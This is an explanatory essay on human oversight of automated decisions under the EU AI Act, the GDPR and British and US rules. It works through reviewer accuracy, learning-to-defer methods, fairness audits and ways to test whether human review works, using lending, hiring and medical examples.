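### Two people for remote biometric identification

Article 14 is strictest about remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately confirmed it.

Suppose each reviewer rejects 60% of false matches and 10% of true ones. If their mistakes are independent, both will accept a false match 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4), compared with 40% for one reviewer. But at least one of them will reject a true match 19% of the time, compared with 10% for one reviewer. The second reviewer helps less if both look at the same blurred photograph and the same similarity score, because they will tend to make the same mistakes. A recital to the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon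 de Reya, allows both people to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator.

EU or national lawmakers can waive the second check in policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. In these settings, a false match could lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry. Article 26 still bars the police from taking a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on a system that identifies people after the event, for instance from recorded video.

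### What the deployer has to provide

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. Poland's employment service would have struggled to meet this standard, since some of its managers prohibited overrides and its advisers were overworked. But the article sets no maximum caseload or minimum time per file, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. Corrêa and colleagues criticise the AI Act for saying too little about how organisations should arrange oversight and how long it should last.

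Legislators have also relaxed a more general training duty. The Act originally required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff were sufficiently "AI literate". The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, requires them only to take measures to support AI literacy, not to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The separate duty to choose trained reviewers for high-risk systems is unchanged.

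Deployers must also monitor their high-risk systems. If they have reason to think a system presents a risk, they must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. A regulated financial institution meets the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in financial services law.

These duties could apply to a group disparity only if the deployer finds it. The 2026 amendments allow deployers to use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias, but only where strictly necessary and where other data, including anonymised or synthetic data, would not be enough. Deployers must restrict access to the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. However, the amendments expressly create no obligation to check for bias, so a lender that never compares groups A and B may never have a reason to suspend its model.

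The Act's logging rule helps with accountability only to a point. Deployers must keep the system's automatically generated logs for at least six months if they control them, unless other law provides otherwise. If a rejected job applicant complains after eight months, the employer may already have deleted the log. Even a log that survives may show only that the recruiter clicked "confirm". Article 26 does not require her to write down her reasons.

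### The right to an explanation

The European Commission's *Article 86* gives affected people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The right covers most uses in Annex III, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies even if a person made the final decision with the system's help. It does not cover systems that are high-risk only because they are part of a regulated product. If a hospital's scanning tool missed a woman's bleed, she would therefore usually have to rely on other law to find out what had happened.

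The usefulness of the right to an explanation will depend on how much detail the deployer has to give. The lender whose software misread the applicant's income might tell her only that a model assessed her finances and an officer confirmed the result. That describes the model's role but leaves her unable to find the mistake. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must let people challenge decisions effectively. On that reading, the lender would have to tell her the income figure it used.

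Article 86 gives her no right to have another person reconsider the refusal. She could ask the lender to correct her income under data protection law, and she could complain to the authorities about a breach of the AI Act. The Act does not settle who would have to compensate her because, as Corrêa and colleagues point out, it does not directly regulate liability.

### When the AI Act's duties begin

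The duties in Articles 14 and 26 were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament and Council said they delayed the duties because technical standards and national authorities were late.

Some systems will be exempt from the duties for longer. If a provider lawfully sold one unit of a system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. The Commission can also limit the requirements, including those in Article 14, for AI in some regulated products if the law on those products protects people at least as well. A hospital's scanning tool might then be subject to the oversight rules in medical device law instead.

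It is less clear when the right in Article 86 takes effect. *Article 113*, which sets the Act's starting dates, keeps 2 August 2026 as the general date and postpones only three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it formally applies already. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed. A lender could therefore argue that nobody can use the right until December 2027.

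### Can the law make reviewers aware of automation bias?

The AI Act requires providers to enable reviewers to remain aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) believe this is the first provision in EU law to name a cognitive bias. They explain in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* why it may be hard to enforce.

The duty falls on the provider, but the deployer controls several causes of automation bias, such as the reviewer's workload and training. A lender could follow every instruction in the provider's manual and still give its officers two minutes per file. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers should share the duty, because the training and support they must give reviewers ought to cover automation bias. This is a reasonable interpretation, but Article 26 does not mention the bias, so a court might not accept it.

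The provider might also do very little, such as adding a warning to the manual. Laux and Ruschemeier consider this insufficient because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. A warning alone may not be effective, since the European bankers and recruiters followed the AI that researchers had warned them about as often as they followed the fair one.

Even if everyone agrees on the duty, a regulator has to prove that someone broke it. Suppose an officer confirms the refusal based on the misread payslip. She may have trusted the model too much, but she may also have misread the payslip herself. The regulator cannot tell which happened from one decision. Researchers usually detect bias by comparing many decisions under controlled conditions, and recreating the officer's work for a court case would be slow and expensive.

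Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect courts to rely on experts who examine the records, the instructions and the time spent on each decision. If the officer had confirmed 40 refusals in 20 minutes, an expert could reasonably conclude from the log that she had not read the files. This still would not prove automation bias, since she might have been rushing to meet a target. A regulator might find it easier to show that the lender had failed to support her properly than to prove what she was thinking.

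Proving bias also requires knowing what an unbiased reviewer would have decided. Laux and Ruschemeier use an example from Langer and colleagues in which a hiring system's provider treats a result as unfair if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate. The system selects four of ten male candidates and three of ten female candidates for interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the result fails the test. But selecting one more woman would make the rates equal, and the employer might reasonably think that such a small difference proves nothing.

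According to Laux and Ruschemeier, the provider's threshold does not bind the reviewer. She would have to consider EU discrimination law, which has relied more on context and judges' intuition than on statistics. A court could therefore struggle to decide whether she had followed the system too readily or had correctly concluded that its selection was fair.

The rule also covers only excessive reliance on AI, not excessive distrust. A provider worried about a fine might design its screens to make reviewers doubt every output. That could lead them to overturn too many correct decisions, as the loan officer did in the earlier example. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that legislators may have preferred human mistakes to letting machines take over decisions. If so, that preference will harm some of the people those mistakes affect.

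Laux and Ruschemeier mainly propose that the technical standards accompanying the Act should refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, including biases other than automation bias. Providers and deployers would then have to update their methods as evidence improves. The weakness is that the research is unsettled, so a company may not know in advance what it has to do. Laux and Ruschemeier accept that the uncertainty is considerable and expect courts to look closely at experts' credentials and independence.

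They also identify a gap in how the Act classifies high-risk systems. A provider can decide that an Annex III system is not high-risk because, for example, it only supports a decision that a person has already made and will properly review. But people can rely too much on a system meant only to support them. The gap is smaller for tools that score individuals, because the Act always treats an Annex III system as high-risk if it profiles people.

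### When a decision is "solely" automated

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives Europeans a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. When a lender relies on the contract or consent exception, it must at least let the applicant obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision.

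Article 22 therefore serves fairness and accountability more directly than safety, since it applies whether or not a person would make fewer mistakes than the machine. It also gives organisations a reason to claim that a person was involved, because it protects applicants only when the decision is solely automated.

In 2023, the EU Court of Justice made that claim harder to sustain. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scored people on how likely they were to meet their payment obligations. After a bank refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA for information about her score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and that the bank made the decision. In case C-634/21, the Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The bank could not explain the score, and otherwise the agency would owe her no explanation under the rules on automated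 decisions.

Laux and Ruschemeier infer that a decision can count as automated even if a person has real authority to change it. They add that complying with the AI Act's oversight rules would not necessarily prevent this. A bank could train its officers, warn them about automation bias and let them override the score, and still break Article 22 of the GDPR if they almost always follow the score.

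The Court did not say what rate of agreement counts as drawing strongly on a score, and a high rate would be a poor test by itself. The stricter loan officer in the earlier example overturned only 378 of 10,000 outputs, so she agreed with the model 96% of the time. But she read the evidence and reduced the number of errors. Someone who approved everything without looking would agree only slightly more often. To tell them apart, a court would need to know what each examined and whether the evidence could have changed their mind.

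The Court gave a fuller account of human review in 2022, in the passenger-records case, C-817/19. A Belgian human rights group had challenged a law under which the authorities automatically compared air passengers' data with databases and risk criteria. The Court noted that in 2018 and 2019, at least five out of six people flagged by the automated checks turned out, on individual review, to be false matches.

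The Court allowed such checks only if an official individually reviews each match by non-automated means. Member states must give these officials clear rules and objective criteria for telling whether a match is genuine and whether the automated check discriminated. The officials must document their reviews so that others can check whether the reviews were lawful. Authorities must give preference to the individual review when it conflicts with the automated result. The Court also ruled out systems that change their own assessment criteria without human review, partly because people might be unable to understand why the system had flagged a passenger and so could not challenge the match.

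Here the same review serves all three purposes, and the error rate makes it much more useful than it was for the lender. Suppose exactly five in six matches are false, so that 500 of 600 flagged passengers are innocent. An official with the loan officer's hit rate of 60% and false-alarm rate of 10% would correctly clear 300 of the innocent passengers and wrongly clear 10 of the other 100. Those 10 could matter a great deal if they included someone planning an attack, and 200 innocent passengers would still face further investigation.

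Corrêa and colleagues cite both judgments as linking human intervention with fairness. The passenger-records judgment supports this link more directly, since it requires officials to look for discrimination. SCHUFA mainly concerns when an organisation has left a decision to a machine and who is then accountable for it.

The GDPR also gives people subject to solely automated decisions a right to meaningful information about the logic involved. In a 2025 case, C-203/22, an Austrian woman could not get a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of how the company had actually used her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It might be enough to tell her how different data would have changed the result.

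In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR, partly to make clear that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. This proposal is separate from the AI omnibus adopted in July 2026, which did not amend the GDPR. The existing wording stays in force unless Parliament and the Council adopt the proposal.

### Meaningful and effective oversight

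The EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* offers definitions more demanding than Article 22. Oversight is "meaningful" if a person's active involvement improves the quality of the system's decisions and is more than a formality. It is "effective" if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, for example by preventing harm or promoting fairness. The EDPS presents these as working definitions, not as an interpretation of the law.

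The original loan officer's review might meet one of the two standards and fail the other. Article 22 concerns whether a person really took part in a decision, not whether they decided well. She examined files and overturned 1,500 decisions, so the lender could argue strongly that its decisions were not solely automated. But if every error is equally serious, her review made the decisions worse, so it was neither meaningful nor effective by the EDPS's definitions.

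Where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS wants deployers to presume that the system is making the decisions and to oversee it accordingly. The EDPS gives the example of a tool that police in Durham, England, introduced in 2017 to classify suspects as having a low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decisions but frequently followed the tool's recommendations. This could reflect automation bias, or the recommendations may often have been right. The presumption is useful because nobody can easily tell which, and it would make the police show that their officers were exercising judgement.

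The EDPS also describes a review in which the people who might have objected had no power. In 2020, England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group could not change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

### Human review in Britain and the United States

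Britain has moved from a general restriction on automated decisions towards reviewing them afterwards. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22, and the new rules have applied since February 2026. Organisations can now automate most significant decisions if they tell people about the decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

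The British law counts a decision as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in it, and ministers can specify further what that phrase covers. Deployers at least know from this that a signature is not enough. But the change makes protection depend more on people challenging decisions. If refused applicants appealed as rarely as the patients in the nH Predict case allegedly did, a British lender would seldom have to reconsider its model's decisions.

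Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, also allowed people to correct wrong data and appeal against adverse decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing, with human review where technically feasible. The applicant with the misread payslip could have corrected her income and had someone decide again. The law required deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination too, but an appeal about one file would probably not reveal such discrimination. Legislators postponed the law until June 2026 and then considered replacing it, so the 2024 text may not match what deployers must do now.

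Under regulations from California's privacy agency, human involvement counts only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A recruiter who confirmed a ranking without opening any résumés would fail this test, so her employer would have to follow the rules for automated decisions. Businesses that already use automated decision systems have until January 2027 to comply.

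In September 2026, California also banned employers from firing people on the basis of AI alone. A manager therefore has to take part before a worker loses their job, whereas an appeal might come after months without pay. But a manager could still fire a delivery driver for a low automated score without asking whether roadworks had delayed him. European courts face much the same question of whether AI alone made the decision when a bank officer signs off on a credit score.

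## Choosing which cases are reviewed, by whom, and testing the review

The AI Act's oversight rules do not require anyone to examine every output, so a deployer with limited staff has to choose which ones people will review. The best choice depends on the review's purpose. To stop harmful mistakes, a lender, for example, should give its officers the decisions that are most likely to be wrong or that would do the most damage if they were. To find out whether it treats groups fairly, it needs enough files from each group, including decisions that nobody had reason to doubt. To be accountable, it has to reopen any decision that the affected person contests, even if the model's confidence score was high.

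Suppose the lender can pay for 2,000 reviews and uses them on the decisions in which its model was least confident. If 600 of those outputs are wrong, the loan officer from the earlier example (with a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 10%) corrects 360 errors and introduces 140 new ones. The lender ends up with 780 errors, compared with 1,000 without review and 1,300 when she reviewed everything. Her review helps this time because the model is wrong in 30% of these cases, and her overrides reduce errors whenever it is wrong in more than one case in seven. This assumes that she is as accurate on difficult files as on easy ones, which may be optimistic.

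### A deferral rule that allows for the reviewer's mistakes

A model's low confidence is a poor reason to refer a case to a human reviewer who is even less reliable on it. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a model that is bad at detecting melanomas without pigment. If the doctor is worse at detecting them, the model should decide those cases itself despite its uncertainty.

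Their method, learning to defer, therefore looks for the rule that makes the whole system's decisions best. Let s be 0 if the model keeps a case and 1 if it passes the case to the reviewer. The rule should minimise the sum, over all cases, of

(1 − s) × (model's loss) + s × (reviewer's loss + cost of a review)

A loss is a number for how bad a decision is. Madras and colleagues calculate it from the probability given to the right answer, but it is simpler to count 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one. If there is no penalty for reviews, the objective gives the deferral rule from the first section, and the case goes to whoever is more likely to be right. Adding a penalty favours the model. Suppose the model has a 30% chance of being wrong about an applicant and the officer has a 20% chance. If the lender counts each review as 0.05 of an error, the expected total is 0.25 for the officer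 and 0.30 for the model, so the officer gets the file. If the penalty were 0.15, the officer's total would be 0.35 and the model would keep the file.

When one kind of mistake is worse than another, the cases most worth reviewing may be ones where the model's estimate is far from 50%. Suppose again that a bad loan costs the lender $10,000 and turning away a good borrower costs $1,000. If an applicant has a 50% chance of repaying, approval has an expected cost of $5,000 and refusal only $500, so refusal is clearly better. The expected cost of the better choice is highest when the chance of repayment is about 91%, where approval and refusal each have an expected cost of about $909. An officer who could find out more about the applicant would save the lender the most money there.

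### A penalty for unequal errors

Madras and colleagues also add a fairness term to the objective. It penalises differences between two groups in the system's final error rates, after the reviewer has decided the cases she received. In the lending example, the lender would minimise

average loss + α × ½ × (gap in wrong-approval rates + gap in wrong-refusal rates)

The lender's model has no gap in wrong approvals and a gap of 10 percentage points in wrong refusals, so the term multiplied by α is 0.05. The number α sets how much accuracy the lender will give up to reduce the gaps.

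In an earlier example, an officer overturned correct decisions three times as often in group B as in group A. She reduced total errors from 10% to 9.4% but left gaps between the groups of 9 points in wrong approvals and 11.6 in wrong refusals, which raises the term to 0.103. The lender should keep her review if α is below about 0.12 and drop it if α is higher. If α is above 8, tossing a coin for every applicant would score better on the objective than using the model alone, because a coin's error rates are the same in both groups. The lender has to choose α, because the mathematics doesn't determine it.

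Madras and colleagues tried the method on data about defendants' reoffending and patients' health. Each "reviewer" was another neural network, not a person, and had information that the model lacked, such as whether a defendant had reoffended violently. On the reoffending data, this reviewer was wrong 24% of the time, compared with 29% for a basic model. The researchers also made a strongly biased reviewer, and an inconsistent one whose answers they reversed 30% of the time for part of the population.

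With the biased reviewer, the system sent cases from the two groups to review at different rates to offset the bias. With the inconsistent reviewer, it sent more cases from the people whom that reviewer judged reliably. The best combinations of reviewer and model were more accurate than either alone, without lowering accuracy for the subgroup where it was lowest.

If the lender's officers are biased against group B, this fairness rule may protect group B's applicants by sending fewer of their files to a person. Someone who thinks human consideration is itself a form of respect could reasonably object that group B now gets less of it. The lender could partly answer this objection by letting any refused applicant ask for a review and giving those reviews to officers whose decisions it has tested for bias.

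### Confident mistakes about one group

Many systems use a simpler rule and send every case in which the model's confidence is below a threshold to a human reviewer. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested how this affects different groups, using five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text. As the model kept fewer cases, its average accuracy on them rose in all five datasets. But accuracy for the group where it was lowest rose less than for the others, and sometimes fell.

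In a dataset where the model judged whether one sentence followed from another, keeping only the more confident half of the cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst-off group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst-off. When the model predicted hair colour in photographs of celebrities, keeping only the more confident cases lowered accuracy for the worst-off group. The more confident the model was about people in that group, the more likely it was to be wrong.

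Jones and colleagues trace the problem to misleading shortcuts in the data. Doctors often treat fluid around the lung with a chest tube, so a model trained to detect fluid in X-rays can learn to detect the tube instead. It may then give a confident negative result for patients who have fluid but no tube, including some whom nobody has diagnosed or treated yet. A rule that refers low-confidence cases to a doctor is least likely to refer those patients, who most need the output checked.

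Jones and colleagues measured performance only on the cases that the model decided itself. To see how the whole system might perform, suppose the lender's model refers 20% of the qualified applicants in each group to the officer. These numbers are also invented. In group A, most wrong refusals are close calls, so the officer receives 300 of the 405. In group B, the model predicts default with high confidence for applicants with career breaks, so she receives only 25 of the 95. Her usual hit and false-alarm rates apply to both groups.

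| Share of qualified applicants wrongly refused | Group A | Group B | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model decides every case | 9% | 19% | 10 |
| Only the cases the model keeps | 2.9% | 17.5% | 14.6 |
| All cases, after the officer decides the rest | 6.3% | 17.5% | 11.2 |

Both groups do better than before, but group A benefits more, so the gap widens even though the officer treats the two groups identically. She could not have prevented this, because most of group B's wrong refusals never reached her.

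Jones and colleagues found that training could partly remedy the problem. They used a method that made the model about equally accurate for every group before it passed on any cases. Keeping only the confident cases then improved accuracy for all groups. But the method requires data on people's groups during training, which a lender may not have.

### Recent work on fair deferral

Data on which group a person belongs to may not be available when a model makes a decision. In *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human–AI Cooperation*, Zhang, Masroor and colleagues (2026) criticise the method of Madras and colleagues for assuming that it is. Their system, PecMan, uses data on sex, age group or race only in training, to build a separate model for each group. For a new image, another component sets the weight of each model and determines whether to involve a clinician.

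Zhang and colleagues report that PecMan balances accuracy, equality between groups and clinicians' workload better than methods that treat fairness and deferral separately. They tested it on existing collections of medical images, so the results do not show how clinicians would behave in a hospital that used PecMan.

Other new deferral methods leave fairness out. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) proposes one with no explicit fairness constraint and warns that in lending, the pattern of deferrals could reveal demographic information. For example, if group B submitted 10% of applications, a system might refer 40% of them to an officer but only 10% of group A's. Anyone who learned that an application had been referred could then raise their estimate that it came from group B from 10% to 31%. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026)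 lists unequal errors between groups among the risks of any deferral system, along with unclear accountability when a model and a person share decisions.

Deferral can also change how well the reviewer performs. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) found that three common deferral methods passed on a disproportionately large share of cases with whichever outcome was rare in the training data. In the chest X-ray data, about 3% of training images belonged to the rarer class. When the methods passed on around 10% of all cases, they passed on 38% to 48% of those in the rarer class. This may be good for safety, but it gives the reviewer an unusually skewed set of cases.

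To find out whether that matters, Pesenti and colleagues asked 226 people to each classify 150 pictures of galaxies as smooth or not smooth. People whose pictures came mostly from one class were less accurate on that class than people who saw a balanced set. The researchers suspect that participants expected a more even mixture and began to doubt correct answers, as students do in a multiple-choice test after too many "B"s in a row. That explanation comes from exploratory analysis, and the results may not apply to reviewing loan files, which is a very different task.

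The classes in this experiment were types of galaxy, not groups of people, so it provides no direct evidence about fairness. But it undermines the assumption in many deferral methods that a reviewer's accuracy on a case does not depend on which other cases she receives. Adding files from a random audit could make an officer's mix of cases less one-sided, and a lender could test whether that helps.

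### An audit of 752 files

A fairness audit has to include decisions the model was confident about, because a deferral rule would miss a problem in those. According to the calculation in the section on unfair outputs, an analyst needs 188 qualified applicants from each group to detect the model's 10-point gap reliably. Half of all applicants are qualified, so she should draw 376 files from each group, or 752 in total.

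A simple random sample of 752 files would contain only about 75 from group B, about 38 of them from qualified applicants. It would miss a gap of this size about half the time. The equal sample solves that problem but overstates the model's overall error rate, since it would contain about 90 errors, or 12%, when the true rate is 10%. To get the overall rate right, the analyst has to give group A's results nine times the weight of group B's.

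The analyst also has to know who was qualified, which is hard for the roughly 391 people in the sample whom the model refused. The lender could find out by giving them all loans, but about 338 would default, costing it nearly $3.4 million at $10,000 each. A careful second assessment of each file is more realistic but introduces mistakes. If the assessor judges 90% of applicants correctly and the mistakes are unrelated to the model's decisions, the measured gap shrinks from 10 points to 9 and the results become more variable. The analyst would then need about 328 apparently qualified applicants per group, or about 1,300 files altogether.

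Even the smaller audit leaves fewer reviews for risky decisions. If the lender still has only 2,000 reviews and no file falls into both sets, the officer can check 1,248 uncertain decisions instead of 2,000. Suppose 150 of the 752 outputs she no longer sees are wrong. She would have corrected 90 of them and added 60 new errors, so the lender ends up with 810 errors instead of 780. The 30 extra errors seem worth accepting to find out that the model wrongly refuses qualified applicants from group B twice as often, but only if the lender then corrects the model.

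The audit covers more than a third of group B's applications but only about 4% of group A's. If the lender held back each audited decision until the analyst had finished, group B's applicants would be much more likely to have to wait. The lender can avoid this by auditing decisions after they take effect, provided it offers a loan to anyone the audit shows it wrongly refused.

### Who should do each review

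The lender cannot refuse to review an appeal just because the model was confident or the audit already has enough files from the applicant's group. It also does not know in advance how many people will appeal. If 3% of the 5,000 refused applicants appeal, it needs 150 more reviews, and if 10% appeal, it needs 500. The officer who confirmed a refusal should not handle the appeal against it, since she would be judging her own work.

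*Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes* (Broccia, Lelii and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to decide where independent reviewers are most useful. The method comes from safety engineering, where analysts look in advance for conditions that could cause an accident. A team maps each step of a process, looks for ways it could treat people unfairly, rates how likely and serious each one is, and proposes changes.

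The researchers applied this to recruitment at an industrial machinery company and a public institution of higher education, and found fairness hazards in up to 27% of the steps and other elements of the process. They suggested changes, including independent review and collective decisions. Staff considered the hazards relevant and most of the changes appropriate, but warned that circumstances at work might hinder them. The study did not measure whether the changes made hiring fairer.

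Different people may also need to look at the same system over different periods. Gaube and colleagues apply the real-time, systemic and compliance layers, described earlier for a hospital scanning tool, to recruitment as well. In their example, applicants record answers to interview questions. Software transcribes the answers, and an AI system trained on 1,000 earlier applicants scores each person's suitability from 0 to 100%. Poor sound causes transcription mistakes, especially for non-native English speakers, and these can lower the score.

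| Layer | Who reviews | What they look at | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Hiring manager | One applicant's recording, with warnings about sound quality and transcription errors | Ignore the score and assess the applicant herself |
| Systemic | Technician | Changes in scores between groups, and fairness measures | Warn the others or stop the scoring system |
| Compliance | Compliance officer | Problems that the others report | Decide whether they are fairness issues, stop the system and propose solutions |

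The warnings in the first layer are useful for both safety and fairness. They show the cause of a mistake, so the manager could discover a badly transcribed interview even if the system reported high confidence in its score, and without knowing whether the applicant belongs to a disadvantaged group. But if the scores were unfair for some other reason, such as favoring a certain way of speaking, the transcript could be perfect and she would get no warning. The technician might still see a difference between groups.

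When Gaube and colleagues filled in their template for the hiring case, they noticed that dividing the work between two people who were both officially in charge of oversight could blur responsibility, because each might assume the other was dealing with a problem. The example also gives rejected applicants no way to contest a score, so an employer that wanted to be accountable to them would have to add someone to hear appeals. It illustrates how to plan oversight and includes no results from a real employer.

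Reviewers who choose their own cases may not choose the ones that matter most. In workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), four groups of three people from computer science and psychology checked an AI's grading of student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many participants tried to check every test, which they found ineffective and frustrating. Others looked for the AI's weak points, made sure that borderline cases got a fair grade, or concentrated on tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade.

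Checking borderline cases makes sense for both safety and fairness, because one point can decide whether a student passes. Choosing the enjoyable tests mainly benefits the reviewer. The workshops explored what reviewers want from their work and did not compare how many mistakes each approach caught. Still, Faas and colleagues have good reason to care about enjoyment, because a bored reviewer may stop paying attention.

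### Checklists and experiments

After choosing cases and reviewers, a deployer still has to test whether the review works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to do this. An auditor with a checklist might ask whether the reviewer has been trained, been told about automation bias, and been given a stop button. An auditor running an experiment would watch reviewers work and measure whether they detect bad outputs and override them correctly.

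Checklists are cheap and easy to repeat. Punzi and colleagues, for example, wrote detailed questions for developers of recruitment software, but they have so far illustrated them only with a simplified case and left empirical evaluation to future work. A lender could also tick every box on a checklist while its officers approved every decision they were given to review.

Experiments measure what reviewers do, but they require expertise and money, and results from one workplace may not apply to another. Nobody has settled how often a deployer should repeat them, such as after it updates the model or hires new staff. To test fairness, the auditor must also choose a standard before counting mistakes. Langer, Lazar and Baum warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, especially if the deployer explains its choices afterwards.

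Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest combining the two, with an experiment when a checklist gives an unclear result. That would save money, but it could miss a deployer that has perfect paperwork but reviewers who catch no errors. Regulators could also test a few deployers at random. Their paper is a proposal and reports no tests, but researchers have already used several of the methods a deployer would need.

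| Test | Main purpose | Has anyone tried it? |
|---|---|---|
| Plant wrong outputs | Safety | Yes, in experiments such as the heart-sound trial |
| Plant biased outputs | Fairness | Yes, in the experiments with bankers, recruiters and members of the public |
| Compare overrides between groups | Fairness | Yes, with records from Allegheny County and Kentucky |
| Compare decisions with later outcomes | Safety and fairness | Yes, with bail judges |
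| Measure who appeals and who wins | Accountability | In part: the nH Predict complaint cites appeal and reversal rates, but nobody designed them as a test |
| Measure the time to a remedy | Accountability | None of the studies of overrides did so |

### Planting errors

To measure an officer's hit rate and false-alarm rate, the lender can mix files with known answers into her ordinary work. It could take old applications and change the model's output to a refusal for borrowers who repaid and to an approval for borrowers who defaulted. It would also include files with correct outputs. If she overturned 60 of 100 wrong outputs and 20 of 200 correct ones, her hit rate would be 60%, give or take 10 percentage points, and her false-alarm rate would be 10%, give or take 4 points.

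The planted files have to resemble real errors. Every borrower with a known outcome once got a loan, so these borrowers may look better on paper than the people the model wrongly refuses now. The officer might therefore catch the planted refusals easily and miss the real ones. The lender should also keep the share of wrong outputs close to what the officer normally sees, because the galaxy experiment suggests people judge differently when the mix changes. It must also make sure no planted decision takes effect.

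Comparing the officer's performance between groups takes more files. If she catches 60% of wrong refusals in group A and 30% in group B, the lender needs about 42 planted refusals from each group to detect the difference reliably. If her false-alarm rates are 5% and 15%, it needs about 141 correct outputs from each. Even a small lender could manage this by spreading the test over a year.

### Reading the override log

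An override log shows how often the officer changes decisions in each group, but a difference between the groups does not show that she is biased. The model is wrong in 9.5% of cases in group A and 14.5% in group B. An officer who corrected 60% of the model's errors and overturned 10% of its correct decisions in both groups would override 14.8% of decisions in group A and 17.3% in group B. To override the same share in each, she would have to be less likely to correct errors in group B, less likely to overturn correct decisions there, or both.

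The log becomes more useful when the lender can see whether the borrowers repaid. If the officer reviewed all 5,000 of the model's refusals at her usual rates, she would approve 750 of them, and only 300 of those borrowers would repay. The lender would learn within a few years that most of these overrides were mistakes.

The lender would not learn whether the 750 applicants whose approvals the reviewer turned into refusals would have repaid. To find out, it could let the model's approval stand in a random tenth of those cases. Of the 75 borrowers, about 45 would repay and 30 would default, at a cost of roughly $300,000 before counting the profit on the good loans. A hospital could not ethically do the same with patients whom a doctor believed to be in danger. The study of bail judges shows a way to test review without such an experiment, because a court's rota had already assigned similar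 defendants to judges with different habits.

### Measuring appeals and remedies

To test an appeal process, the lender should measure both how well it decides cases and how many of the wrongly refused applicants it reaches. Suppose the model wrongly refused 500 people, and 40 of them are among the 100 applicants who appeal. The reviewer reverses 36 of those 40 refusals and 6 of the other 60. She corrects 90% of the wrongful refusals she sees, and 42% of appeals succeed, but only 7% of the people wrongly refused get a remedy.

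The lender needs its audit to estimate that 500, since the other 464 people never appear among the successful appeals. It should also compare the groups, because if most people who appeal come from group A, even a perfect appeal reviewer could widen the gap in wrong refusals.

The time to a remedy should run from the day someone complains to the day the lender puts the decision right. If the lender stopped counting when it sent its first reply, it could report a quick response even though the applicant waited another three months for her loan. An average can also hide long waits, so the lender should report the longest waits alongside the typical one.

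When a fault affects many people, such as software that misreads payslips, the lender should measure how long it takes to find and correct every affected decision. An applicant who never complained may have been paying a higher interest rate elsewhere all that time.
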